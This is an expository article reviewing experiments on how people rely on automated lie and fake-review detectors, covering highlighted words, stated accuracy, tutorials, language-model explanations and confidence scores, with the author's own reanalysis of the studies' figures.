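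The weakness of this procedure is the second judge. If unaided judges are right 51.1% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the detector's, the procedure should get about 70% of the reviews right. Replacing both people's judgments with coin flips would give 68.5%. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from giving the detector a vote that nobody can ignore, yet the procedure needs a second person for about half of the reviews. It seems much better suited to dermatologists, whose own judgments are clearly better than chance.

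### Random highlighting and a detector that is right half the time

Lai and Tan's results suggest that judges trust a label more when almost anything accompanies it. For one group, the program highlighted as many words as usual but chose them at random. Agreement with the label still rose from 64.4% to 73.4%. Real highlights raised it to 78.7%, so random ones produced almost two-thirds of the same effect. The remaining difference was too large to attribute to chance, which suggests that judges did draw some information from the real highlights.

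Random highlighting also improved accuracy, but only because this detector was much better than the judges. It could lower accuracy where the detector is worse than the judges. For example, if a judge who is right 70% of the time follows a detector's label on six reviews in ten, and the detector is no better than chance (50%) on an unfamiliar topic, the judge's accuracy drops to 58%.

Lai and Tan told further groups that the detector was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, although its labels were the same as before and it was still right 87% of the time. For some groups they also gave the percentage as a frequency, adding to the 50% figure, for example, that the machine "is correct 5 out of 10 times".

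| What judges were told about accuracy | Agreement with the label | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| 50%, with the frequency | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 70.1% |
| 60%, with the frequency | 74.3% | 69.6% |
| 60% | 76.9% | 72.7% |
| 70% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| 87% | 79.6% | 74.6% |

Judges' agreement with the detector depended more on whether they saw an accuracy figure than on how high the figure was. Judges who read that the detector was 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing when there are only two possible answers, followed it ten percentage points more often than judges who read nothing about its accuracy. Lowering the stated figure from 87% to 50% reduced agreement by only about five points.

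The wording "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of this effect. Agreement fell from 74.5% to 66.8%, which was not significantly different from agreement in the group given no figure. Frequency wording had much less effect on the 60% claim, where agreement fell only from 76.9% to 74.3%. People may immediately think of a coin toss when they read "5 out of 10" but not "6 out of 10". Lai and Tan connect the results with earlier research in which people, including doctors, had trouble acting on percentages.

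Some of this reliance on the detector is reasonable. A judge who is right 51% of the time would do better by always following a detector that is right 60% of the time. But judges need to know their own accuracy to see this, and these judges were never shown theirs. Many had only a vague idea of it. When Lai and Tan asked people to estimate how many reviews they had judged correctly, about 42% picked the right range, 40% guessed too low and 18% guessed too high.

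### Teaching people what the detector has learned

A lesson beforehand might help if highlighted words don't mean much to people. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried this in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, using the same reviews and a similar detector, which was 86.3% accurate. The word "Chicago" is one of the strongest signs of a fake in this corpus because people who imagine a stay there tend to name the city rather than particular places in it. A judge who sees only the highlighted word has no way of knowing that.

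Some participants read guidelines, drawn from earlier papers, that turned word patterns like those in Ott's detector into rules. For example, fake reviews contain more about things outside the hotel and more superlatives, while genuine ones give more specific spatial details. Other participants worked through ten example reviews. They judged each one first and then saw the right answer, the detector's label and its ten most important words, coloured green if they counted towards genuine and red if towards fake. Lai and colleagues picked the examples at random or with algorithms. One algorithm was designed to cover as many important words as possible, and another to repeat them at intervals.

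In the first of three experiments, each with 480 people, participants took a tutorial or none and then judged 20 reviews without further help. Accuracy after the tutorials was around 60%. Every tutorial group did better than the group without one, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and for the randomly chosen examples. The specially selected examples were no better than random ones. About 90% of participants who got both guidelines and examples called the tutorial useful, which was more enthusiasm than their scores justified.

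A smaller study with 16 engineering students, who thought aloud as they worked, helps explain the modest gains. Of the 12 who saw examples, seven only memorised words or matched patterns. One recited that "my husband", "I" and "Chicago" were deceptive. All 12 were confused about why certain words suggested a review was fake or genuine, and made up reasons that helped them remember.

The second experiment gave everyone the combined tutorial and then varied the help they got during the task. Blue highlights did not clearly improve accuracy. Red and green highlights raised it from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the label, the guidelines and a statement that the detector was about 86% accurate did not significantly improve it further. Lai and colleagues see this as encouraging for human control, because people did nearly as well with coloured words alone as when they were also shown the detector's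 answer.

But judges can nearly read the answer from the colours. The detector reaches its verdict by adding up weights, and the colours show which way the largest ones point. In an example from Lai and colleagues, seven of the ten highlighted words are red and three are green, and the review is fake. A judge can often work out the label by counting colours, without learning anything about reviews. Testing judges with the colours removed would show what they had learned. In the first experiment, where people had no help after the lesson, there was only a small gain.

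The tutorials did not clearly raise the best results either. Accuracy with full assistance was no higher than in the 2019 experiment, where people had only three practice reviews, although comparisons between separate experiments are rough.

Lai and colleagues also report that 26 of the 320 people who had red and green highlights (8.1%) scored higher than the detector on their own 20 reviews, compared with two of the 480 people in the first experiment. They see this as some hope that people and AI could outperform AI alone, but luck could account for most of these higher scores. Over 20 reviews, someone who is right 70% of the time will beat a detector that is right 86.3% of the time in about 7% of cases, if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. The judges' mistakes were probably related to the detector's, since they saw its highlights, and some judges were surely better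 than others. Even so, 20 reviews per person are too few to identify anyone who could reliably beat the detector.

The third experiment compared the simple detector's highlights with those from BERT, an early language model from Google that Lai and colleagues had fine-tuned on the reviews. BERT was the better detector, at 90.9% accuracy, but people were most accurate with the simple detector's highlights, whether or not they had taken a tutorial. A tutorial helped with every kind of highlight. One set of BERT's highlights was at a disadvantage because it had no red and green. The other set had those colors, but people still did worse with it than with the simple detector's highlights. It came from a method called LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each of the larger model's predictions. So a more accurate detector can give people less useful reasons. Today's language models are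 far larger than BERT, but unlike BERT, they can also describe their reasons in sentences.

### Explanations in sentences

The students complained that nobody told them why "Chicago" was suspicious. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, asked language models for the missing explanation. They trained a simple classifier on Ott's reviews many times and kept the 30 words that strongly indicated a genuine or fake review every time. Then they gave the list to four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, and asked what patterns in the reviews might explain why these words were predictive.

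The answers reduce to nine descriptions. One, based on "location", "street", "river" and "Michigan", is that genuine reviews often mention concrete places and landmarks. Another, based on "husband" and "vacation", is that fake reviewers use family roles to make up a plausible story. A third, based on "Chicago", "hotel" and "millennium", is that fakes often use generic terms and prominent place or brand names.

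A language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any list of words, so Qu and colleagues tested whether the descriptions were true of the reviews. They had each model classify the reviews with and without the descriptions, which raised accuracy by two to five percentage points, to between 60% and 70%. This is some evidence that the descriptions capture real patterns, though the models were classifying the same reviews that the words had come from. The models were still far less accurate than the simple word-counting classifier. Without the descriptions, they caught only 19% to 48% of the fakes.

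Haiku 4.5's accuracy depended on the source of the descriptions. It got 66.9% of the reviews right with no descriptions and 69.6% with descriptions based on the classifier's words. When it wrote the descriptions itself, it did worse than with none, getting 62.7% right with descriptions based on 60 sample reviews and 59.9% with descriptions based on its general knowledge. Someone who asks a chatbot how to spot a fake review may get advice like the descriptions based on general knowledge.

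Qu and colleagues also tried the descriptions on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A classifier trained on word counts from Chicago reviews got 74.0% of these right. One that used only scores for how well each review fitted the nine descriptions got 71.7%, and one that used both got 77.9%. The descriptions therefore added something that carried over to other cities, where a word like "Chicago" is of little use. The classifier that used only the descriptions caught 86% of the fakes, compared with 60% for the one that used only word counts. However, it also wrongly flagged about 43% of the genuine reviews, compared with 12%. A person who applied the nine descriptions as rules might therefore accuse many honest guests of writing fake reviews.

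Qu and colleagues summarise a separate experiment with 220 participants, in which those who had seen the descriptions were later significantly better at detecting fakes without the machine than those who had seen only the highlighted words. The researchers also ran a laboratory study in which eight people judged eight reviews with the detector's label and highlighted words, and also did the task with descriptions added. All eight found the words alone confusing. With the descriptions, they began to talk about patterns instead of single words, and seven of them accepted the descriptions that matched their own ideas and rejected the rest.

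Qu and colleagues interpret this selectiveness as a sign of calibrated trust. It may well be healthier than accepting everything, but the laboratory study reports interviews, not accuracy, so it can't show that people relied on the detector more when it was right. Another reason to doubt their interpretation is that people who judge reviews by their own ideas about fakes perform near chance, so agreement with those ideas is a poor test of whether an explanation is correct.

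Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, built explanations around people's own ideas of what makes a review look fake. They interviewed ten people and turned the answers, such as a lack of personal detail or an exaggerated tone, into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained its verdict in everyday terms. Then 166 online shoppers compared these explanations with highlighted words from an older kind of detector, for six reviews each.

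The shoppers strongly preferred the sentences to the highlighting. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (sentences much better), the average rating was 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for increasing trust in the system and 1.20 for helping with the decision. Some of these ratings were so highly correlated (up to 0.99) that they probably reflect one general preference. Many participants, much like the students in 2020, couldn't tell what the highlighting meant.

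None of this shows that the shoppers became better at spotting fakes. Naveed and colleagues didn't measure detection accuracy, and ChatGPT had classified all the reviews in the comparison correctly, so nobody saw a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict. In their instructions, the researchers also asked for reasons that match how people think, whether or not those reasons produced the verdict.

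One of the printed explanations shows the risk. ChatGPT correctly called a toy review fake, mainly because the reviewer described the toy as both a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son, which ChatGPT considered a contradiction. A parent of two children could easily have bought it twice. The explanation does have an advantage over a blue "Chicago", because a reader can check it against the review. But a shopper inclined to trust the verdict might not bother, and the same argument would have sounded just as convincing if the review had been genuine.

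## Reliance that matches the detector's quality

In Lai and Tan's experiment, judges followed the detector's wrong labels only a little less often than its right ones. Ideally they would have followed the right labels and rejected the wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Following a wrong label is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Nobody can avoid both errors entirely without already knowing which statements are lies, so in practice appropriate reliance is a matter of degree.

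Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser but reject a particular recommendation. Attitudes are therefore only a rough guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a questionnaire on how far they relied on an AI explained about 18% of the variation in how much they agreed with its advice.

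Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance, because judges often agree with a label by chance. To tell whether the label made a difference, an experimenter needs to know what the judge would have said without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore had judges answer before and after seeing the label. They counted only the cases where the first answer and the label differed, because only then does a judge have to choose between them.

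### Two judges with the same accuracy

Team accuracy can hide large differences in reliance. Suppose that Anna and Ben each judge 100 statements and get 55 right on their own. They then see the labels of a detector that is right about 75 of the statements, and can change their answers:

| First answer | Detector's label | Statements | Anna right in the end | Ben right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
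| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 35 | 28 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 71 | 71 |

Anna and Ben both finished with 71 right answers. But Anna over-relied on the detector 12 times and under-relied on it 7 times, while Ben under-relied on it 19 times and never over-relied on it.

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures that show this difference:

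relative AI reliance = right labels the judge switched to / right labels that contradicted the judge

relative self-reliance = wrong labels the judge resisted / wrong labels that contradicted the judge

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 100%, and higher is better. Anna's relative AI reliance is 80% (28 out of 35), and her relative self-reliance is 20% (3 out of 15). Ben's figures are 46% and 100%.

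Anna's two figures add up to 100%, which means she switched equally often for right and wrong labels (80% of the time) and showed no ability to tell them apart. Ben switched for 46% of the right labels that contradicted him and none of the wrong ones. Subtracting 100% from the sum of the two measures gives the gap between these switching rates, which is a useful measure of discernment.

The difference between Anna and Ben would matter once the detector's accuracy changed. On a new topic, the detector might be right only half the time. If Anna and Ben kept their own accuracy and switching habits, and their errors were unrelated to the detector's, Anna would get about 51% right and Ben about 65%. With a detector that was right 95% of the time, Anna would get about 87% and Ben about 75%.

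Schemmer and colleagues also suggest that reliance is appropriate only if it leads to complementarity. To meet this standard, a judge who starts out less accurate than the detector must reject more wrong labels than right ones. Anna rejected 3 wrong labels and 7 right ones, and Ben rejected 15 wrong and 19 right, so both fail. The standard seems too strict for lie detection. A judge who can do no better than chance should accept every label from a 75% accurate detector, but would then only match its accuracy, which also counts as failing. Schemmer and colleagues say that if nobody can spot a pattern in a detector's errors, the best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate, the judge or the detector.

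In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) calculate how much performance Lai and Tan's judges lost by following the detector too often or too rarely overall, and how much they lost by following it in the wrong cases. Judges who saw shaded words and judges who saw the detector's accuracy lost about the same amount from the wrong overall level of reliance, but those who saw the accuracy lost less from following the detector in the wrong cases. It is a little surprising that a figure that was the same for every review helped judges decide when to follow the detector. Perhaps it led them to override the detector mainly on the reviews they felt surest about.

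### What explanations did to each kind of error

Schemmer and colleagues used their two measures to test whether explanations help people judge whether hotel reviews are fake. Their detector, a support vector machine, was 86% accurate on Ott's reviews, but they picked the reviews so that each judge saw eight that it labelled correctly and eight that it got wrong. The 199 judges, recruited online, did not know the detector's accuracy. After giving their first answer, half saw only the detector's label. The other half also saw the words that had influenced the detector most, coloured according to the verdict each word supported.

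| | Label only | Label and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (relative AI reliance) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlights made judges who had started with a wrong answer more likely to switch to right advice, although the result is borderline (*p* = 0.05). They made no significant difference to how often judges resisted wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations can reduce under-reliance, and that the judges did not simply follow the detector more, because they would then have resisted wrong advice less often.

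They also take the 71.9% as a sign that judges could recognise wrong advice, but judges who saw only the label switched about as often when a label that contradicted them was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right (29.6%). They mostly kept their first answer either way. Among judges who saw highlights, the figures were 30.6% and 38.9%, a gap of about eight points instead of one and a half. The larger gap may reflect real discernment, but each of the four rates has a standard error of about three points, so chance could easily account for the increase.

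The effect on accuracy was small partly because the mix of reviews was unusual. Half the detector's labels were wrong, so switching did harm about as often as good. If the detector had been right 86% of the time, as it normally was, the same switching habits would have given an accuracy of about 64% without highlights and 68% with them, assuming the judges' errors were unrelated to the detector's. Accepting every label would have given 86%. In ordinary use, these judges' reluctance to switch would have lowered their accuracy far more than their occasional switches to a wrong label. Schemmer and colleagues point out that answering first may have made the judges reluctant, because people tend to stick to an answer they have already given.

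The explanations changed behaviour without changing trust, which averaged 4.45 out of 7 in one group and 4.40 in the other. Judges who trusted the detector more were more likely to switch to its advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Making people trust a detector more would therefore probably lead them to reject right advice less often but accept wrong advice more often.

Newer experiments with explanations in sentences have had similar problems. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that such explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Appropriate reliance probably rose because people followed the AI more often in general, which helps when the AI is usually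 right.

The opposite approach is to make people more cautious. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a language model's advice. The researchers tried a permanent warning, highlighting of words with high model uncertainty, and advice that only hinted at the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not make reliance more appropriate. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

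Fluent explanations may not help, partly because a language model can write them for either verdict. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which also uses Schemmer's measures, the researchers told ChatGPT that a review was genuine or deceptive and asked it to explain why in under 50 words.

### When nobody says how good the detector is

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, varied the detector's quality and whether judges knew about it. They used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, and a panel questioned them. The real one had to answer truthfully, but the other two could lie. The contestants shared $250 for every panellist who guessed wrong.

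In one transcript, the contestants all claim to be William Hackett, an army captain who has climbed the highest mountain on five continents. When a panellist asks how high Mount Whitney is, one contestant answers 20,000 feet, another 14,400 and the third 14,496. Readers can use this kind of knowledge as well as the way people talk. The researchers left out episodes where most of the panel had relied on looks or voices.

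The detector was OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions that explained the game. It picked the real person in 74 of 132 transcripts, or 56%, compared with 33% for guessing. Bhattacharya and colleagues then drew three sets of five transcripts. GPT-4 had been right about one transcript in the first set, two in the second and three in the third, so the sets represented detectors that were right 20%, 40% and 60% of the time.

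Each of 545 Americans read one set of transcripts, picked a contestant in each and said how confident they were. They then saw the detector's picks beside their own and could keep their answers or switch. They earned $3 if their final answer on one randomly chosen transcript was correct. About half of the judges learned how many of the detector's five picks were right, but not which ones.

| Detector's accuracy | Did judges know it? | Accuracy alone | Switched | Final accuracy | Change in points |
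|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% | −2.2 |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

(The text of the paper describes the −0.4 as a gain, but the printed accuracy rates show a small loss.)

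The loss of 4.6 points and both gains of about 10 points were statistically significant, and the changes with the 40% detector were not.

Judges who didn't know the detector's quality switched to its pick about equally often whether it was good or bad. Switching helps only if the detector is more likely to be right than the judge, and these judges had to guess whether it was. Whichever detector they had, they expected on average between 2.7 and 2.9 of its five picks to be right, which was nearly correct for the 60% detector and far too high for the 20% one.

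Bhattacharya and colleagues describe the choice with three probabilities: the judge's own chance of being right, the detector's real chance, and the chance the judge expects the detector to have. A judge who doesn't know the detector's real chance switches to its answer when the expected chance is higher than their own, and the switch does harm if the real chance is lower than their own. With the 20% detector, judges who were right 30% of the time were taking advice that they expected to be right more than half the time. Telling them the real figure corrects that expectation. With the 60% detector there was little to correct, which would explain why telling people the real figure hardly changed how often they switched.

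### How much did disclosure repair?

Disclosure made people more careful with the poorer detectors. They switched about eight percentage points less often with the 20% detector and seven points less often with the 40% one. These differences remained when the researchers controlled for judges' confidence and how hard they found each transcript.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. With the 20% detector, judges finished with almost the same accuracy whether or not they knew its quality. The uninformed judges fell from 137 right answers out of 455 to 116, while the informed judges went from 116 to 114. Both groups had received the same transcripts and no advice when they gave their first answers, so the difference in their starting scores was probably luck. Comparing the changes in score accounts for that difference, but a group that starts with more right answers can also lose more of them.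 The benefit of knowing the detector's quality is clearer with the 40% detector, where informed judges finished 6.5 points higher, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. That test treats each person's five answers as independent, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is.

Informed judges could also have been much more accurate. A detector that picks the real person only 20% of the time is worse than guessing, so its pick is evidence against that contestant. Each of the other two is the real person 40% of the time, on average. A judge who always chose one of them would have been right about 40% of the time, much better than 25%. In some cases the experiment didn't allow this, because judges who had picked the same contestant as the detector could not switch.

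Judges who always followed the 60% detector would have been right 60% of the time, but the final answers of those who knew its accuracy were right only 46% of the time. Overconfidence is a likely reason. On average, they put their own chance of being right at about 60%, when it was really 36%, so the detector seemed no better than their own judgment. Bhattacharya and colleagues treat this stated confidence as the judges' own ability when they explain decisions to switch to the detector's answer. That may describe how the choice seemed to the judges, but it hides how much they under-relied on the detector.

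Bhattacharya and colleagues say that expectations entirely explain the undue reliance on poor detectors when their quality is hidden. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Judges were about four percentage points more likely to switch for each additional detector pick they expected to be right. But they stated their expectations at the end, so some may have adjusted them to fit what they had done. When the researchers asked smaller groups beforehand and paid for correct answers, the expectations were similar, at 3.0 to 3.3 correct picks out of five. Asking first also changed how often people switched, though, so thinking about a detector's accuracy may itself affect reliance. These are also expectations of AI from about 2024. People who have since used much stronger models may well expect more, which would make it easier for a weak detector to mislead them.

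### Each detector had its own transcripts

One objection is that the three detectors differed in more than accuracy, since each came with its own five transcripts and some sets were harder than others. Before seeing any advice, judges got 27.8% right on the 20% detector's set, 40.8% on the 40% detector's and 36.9% on the 60% detector's. The transcripts that misled GPT-4 seem to have misled people too, since 27.8% is significantly worse than guessing.

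The loss with the 20% detector and the gain with the 60% detector come from different transcripts, which weakens any comparison between detectors of different quality. With only five transcripts in each set, one or two odd ones could change the results considerably. The experiment may also understate the harm from a bad detector, which in real use would make mistakes on easy statements too, where judges are more often right without it. The comparison between informed and uninformed judges is more reliable because both groups read the same transcripts. A better test of detector quality would use the same transcripts throughout and vary only the detector's picks.

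The disclosure was also more precise than any real one could be, because judges learned exactly how many of the five picks in front of them were right. A real accuracy figure comes from earlier cases, and a detector that got 60% of those right may do much worse on a new topic. Judges given the old figure would then have the same problem as judges told nothing.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, also found that the benefit of advice depends on both its quality and whether people use it, though their task was to detect AI-written text rather than lies. Students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, then saw an estimate from GPT-4, fellow students or linguists. They measured reliance by how far each student moved from their first estimate towards the advice. Students moved further towards GPT-4's estimates than towards their peers',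 and their accuracy improved mainly when they relied on good advice. When the advice was far from their own estimate, students were more likely to use it at all but gave it less weight.

### Do trained judges rely better?

Training might help people see when a detector is wrong, or it might only make them surer of themselves. In *Technology dominance in complex decision making*, Jensen, Lowry and colleagues (2010) gave a detector to students and law-enforcement officers who were judging recorded interviews that contained high-stakes lies. The detector made both groups more accurate. The students relied on it more than the officers, but both groups often discounted its recommendations. The officers often didn't look at the detector's explanation when it contradicted them.

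Jensen and colleagues were testing a theory that such systems help most when they are sophisticated and their users are experienced. The officers did not benefit more than the students, and it is unclear whether they were right to rely on the detector less. Police officers working alone detect lies with about 56% accuracy on average, little better than the 54% for people in general. Radiologists reading knee scans have a much better reason to overrule a machine because their unaided accuracy is far higher.

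Some of the resistance may have been reasonable, because detectors of that period were often weak. In *Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-aided Credibility Assessment*, Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins (2009) showed 167 business students ten interviews with people who might have cheated. One version of their detector analysed the interviewee's language. A second calculated a verdict from the student's answers to questions about their impressions of the interviewee, and a third combined both methods.

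| What the detector used | Detector's accuracy | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (No detector) | – | 51.7% |
| Language | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| Students' impressions | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Both | 62.4% | 55.2% |

Language analysis gave a small but statistically significant improvement. Students who had that version caught about 57% of the cheats and wrongly accused about 46% of the honest interviewees, compared with 53% and 49% for those without a detector.

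Students accepted more of the recommendations when the detector asked for their impressions. Jensen and colleagues had hoped for this because people may feel that such a recommendation is partly their own. But the students were no more accurate, and the version that used only impressions was no better than guessing. A detector that works from a judge's impressions will tend to repeat what the judge already thinks, so some of the extra agreement may not have been reliance. In *Effects of Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-Aided Credibility Assessment* (2011), a journal article on the same approach, Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins again note that detectors were not accurate enough and that users often resisted them.

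Untrained judges in *User experiences with an unobtrusive decision aid for deception detection* also improved with a detector's help, and would have improved more if they had followed it more. They turned to it mostly when they were unsure of their own answer. This habit is sensible if judges tend to be unsure when they are wrong, but a judge who is often confident and wrong will ignore the detector in many of the cases where it could help.

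Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues (2013), in *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?*, suggest that experts may ignore these systems because a machine that contradicts them threatens their sense of being good at their job. Experts who used the systems did not become more accurate as the systems improved. Earlier research had found that people take unwelcome information more objectively after affirming their worth in an unrelated area, so Elkins and colleagues tried such an exercise before a lie-detection task. If threat is the main problem, a better explanation or accuracy figure may do little to help an officer who has already decided not to look at it.

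## How the detector's confidence and the timing of its advice affect judges

An accuracy figure is the same for every statement, so judges can't use it to work out which verdicts to doubt. Many detectors also attach a confidence score to each verdict, which could help judges do this. The timing of the verdict may matter too, because people who have already made up their minds may take less notice of advice.

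### What a confidence score means

A confidence score applies to a single verdict, unlike a detector's stated accuracy, which covers all of its verdicts. A detector that is right about 75% of statements may have very high confidence in one verdict and very low confidence in the next. Its confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes this as the usual expectation of a confidence value. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) points out that neural networks often don't meet it, because many of their high-confidence answers are wrong and some of their low-confidence answers are right.

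A detector's confidence scores can be calibrated without helping a judge choose which verdicts to check. One detector might report 75% confidence in every verdict, while another reports 95% in half of its verdicts and 55% in the rest. If both are calibrated, both are right 75% of the time, but only the second detector's scores show the judge which verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

Like precision, calibration depends on the base rate of lies. Suppose a detector calibrated on equal numbers of lies and truths gives a statement a 90% chance of being a lie. A lie is nine times as likely as a truth to get that score. With 19 truths for every lie, the odds that the statement is a lie would be 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. Judges therefore have good reason to discount high lie scores from such a detector when lies are rare.

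### An invented detector with five levels of confidence

Loconte and colleagues tested how judges respond to a detector's confidence scores. Their paper, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in final form in 2026. They recruited 493 people online and analysed the answers of 373. Nearly all those excluded had either failed to set a slider as instructed or could not recall the detector's accuracy afterwards.

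Each judge read ten short accounts of surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. A note gave a reason the writer might have lied, such as getting more money from an insurer. The deceptive accounts mixed lies into otherwise true stories.

The researchers had no real detector and made up its verdicts themselves. Because they knew which accounts were deceptive, they could make the verdicts right 89% of the time for one group of judges and 54% of the time for the other. They told each group how accurate its detector was. Each verdict was a score from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly truthful), and a score further from zero meant more confidence. Confidence had five levels, from "indecisive" (less than 10 points from zero) to "very confident" (at least 40 points). Judges answered on the same scale, using a slider that started at zero.

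Judges moved further from a detector's verdict as its confidence rose, although Loconte and colleagues had predicted the opposite for the 89% detector. Judges' answers to lie verdicts were on average 19.4 points closer to "truthful" than the detector's score, while their answers to truth verdicts were only 5.3 points closer to "lie". From the lowest to the highest confidence level, the average move away from a lie verdict grew from 7.9 to 26.4 points with the 89% detector and from 5.8 to 39.5 points with the 54% detector. In the final version of their paper, Loconte and colleagues still conclude that people deviate more from a confident detector, especially when it predicts deception.

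Judges did not outperform either detector. The better detector had an AUC of 0.90 alone, and the judges who used it had an AUC of 0.76. The weaker detector had an AUC of 0.54 alone, and the judges who used it had an AUC of 0.57, which was not significantly higher. Nobody judged the accounts without a detector, so the experiment can't show how much either one helped. But the difference between 0.76 and 0.57 shows that judges made considerable use of the better detector's advice.

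### Do people reject confident accusations?

The distance between a judge's answer and the detector's score is a poor measure of rejection. Suppose a judge always halves the score. If the detector gives −5, the judge answers −2.5, a distance of 2.5 points. If the detector makes a more confident accusation of −45, the judge answers −22.5, a distance of 22.5 points. The second distance is nine times the first, even though the judge discounted both scores by the same fraction and is much more suspicious of the second statement.

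The real judges' average answers can be estimated by adding their average move to the typical score at each confidence level. For lie verdicts, this gives:

| Detector's confidence | Typical score | Judge who halves every score | Judges with the 89% detector | Judges with the 54% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | −5.0 | −2.5 | +2.9 | +0.8 |
| Poorly confident | −14.5 | −7.3 | −2.9 | +1.4 |
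| Moderately confident | −24.5 | −12.3 | −9.6 | −3.5 |
| Confident | −34.5 | −17.3 | −9.3 | −7.3 |
| Very confident | −45.0 | −22.5 | −18.6 | −5.5 |

The 89% detector's most confident accusations made judges the most suspicious. With the 54% detector, suspicion levelled off at the highest confidence levels, but the small difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. When judges rejected an accusation by reaching the opposite verdict, it was mostly a low-confidence one.

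A straight line fits the averages for lie and truth verdicts fairly well:

judge's answer ≈ 7 + 0.56 × score (89% detector)

judge's answer ≈ 7 + 0.37 × score (54% detector)

Judges kept a little over half of the better detector's score and a little over a third of the weaker one's, then shifted about 7 points towards "truthful" in both cases. If the scores are read as probabilities, the average judge began to suspect a lie only when the better detector put the chance of one at about 63%, or the weaker detector at about 69%.

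Judges' lean towards "truthful" explains why they moved further from lie verdicts than from truth verdicts. If they had only discounted the detector's advice, they would have moved equally far from both, by about 12 points on average. The lean added 7 points to the move away from lie verdicts, making it 19, and took 7 from the move away from truth verdicts, making it 5. This lean is a form of truth bias, and it was about as large when the detector was undecided as when it was very confident. In Loconte and colleagues' own analysis, the detector's confidence had no significant effect on the lean once lie and truth verdicts were taken together. The asymmetry is therefore good evidence that judges favour "truthful", but not that confident accusations make them less willing to follow the detector.

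Loconte and colleagues also measured how far judges moved their answers, regardless of direction. The moves grew with the detector's confidence for lie verdicts, but not significantly for truth verdicts. A fixed discount and a fixed lean would together produce much the same pattern, because both push the answer towards "truthful" after a lie verdict but partly cancel out after a truth verdict.

### Were the judges wrong to move?

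The researchers had set the confidence levels at random, so a low-confidence verdict was right as often as a high-confidence one. The confidence scores therefore added nothing to the verdicts, which is why each detector's AUC was almost the same as its accuracy. Judges would have done best to ignore the scores, but they had no way of knowing this.

For a judge who knew only the detector's accuracy, the best answer to any lie verdict from the 89% detector would be −39, which corresponds to being 89% sure of a lie. By that standard, judges who saw a lie verdict were about 20 points too trusting of the writers when the detector was very confident, and about 42 points too trusting when it was indecisive.

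For the 54% detector, the best answer to any lie verdict would be −4. A judge who saw a score of −45 should therefore have moved 41 points towards "truthful". Judges moved 39.5 points, so the largest "rejection" in the experiment was almost exactly right. When the same detector gave very confident truth verdicts, judges moved only about 23 points, which left them far too sure that the writer was honest.

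The AUC must have fallen from 0.90 to 0.76 because judges' adjustments varied from one answer to another. The discount alone would not have lowered it, since AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and shrinking every score by the same fraction and adding 7 points leaves that order unchanged. The adjustments had standard deviations between about 19 and 30 points at each confidence level. After allowing for the detector's accuracy, confidence and verdict, consistent differences in how far individual judges leaned made up only about 7% of the remaining variation, and differences between statements made up about 6%. Persuading judges to accept confident accusations might help a little, but much of the loss seems to come from inconsistency.

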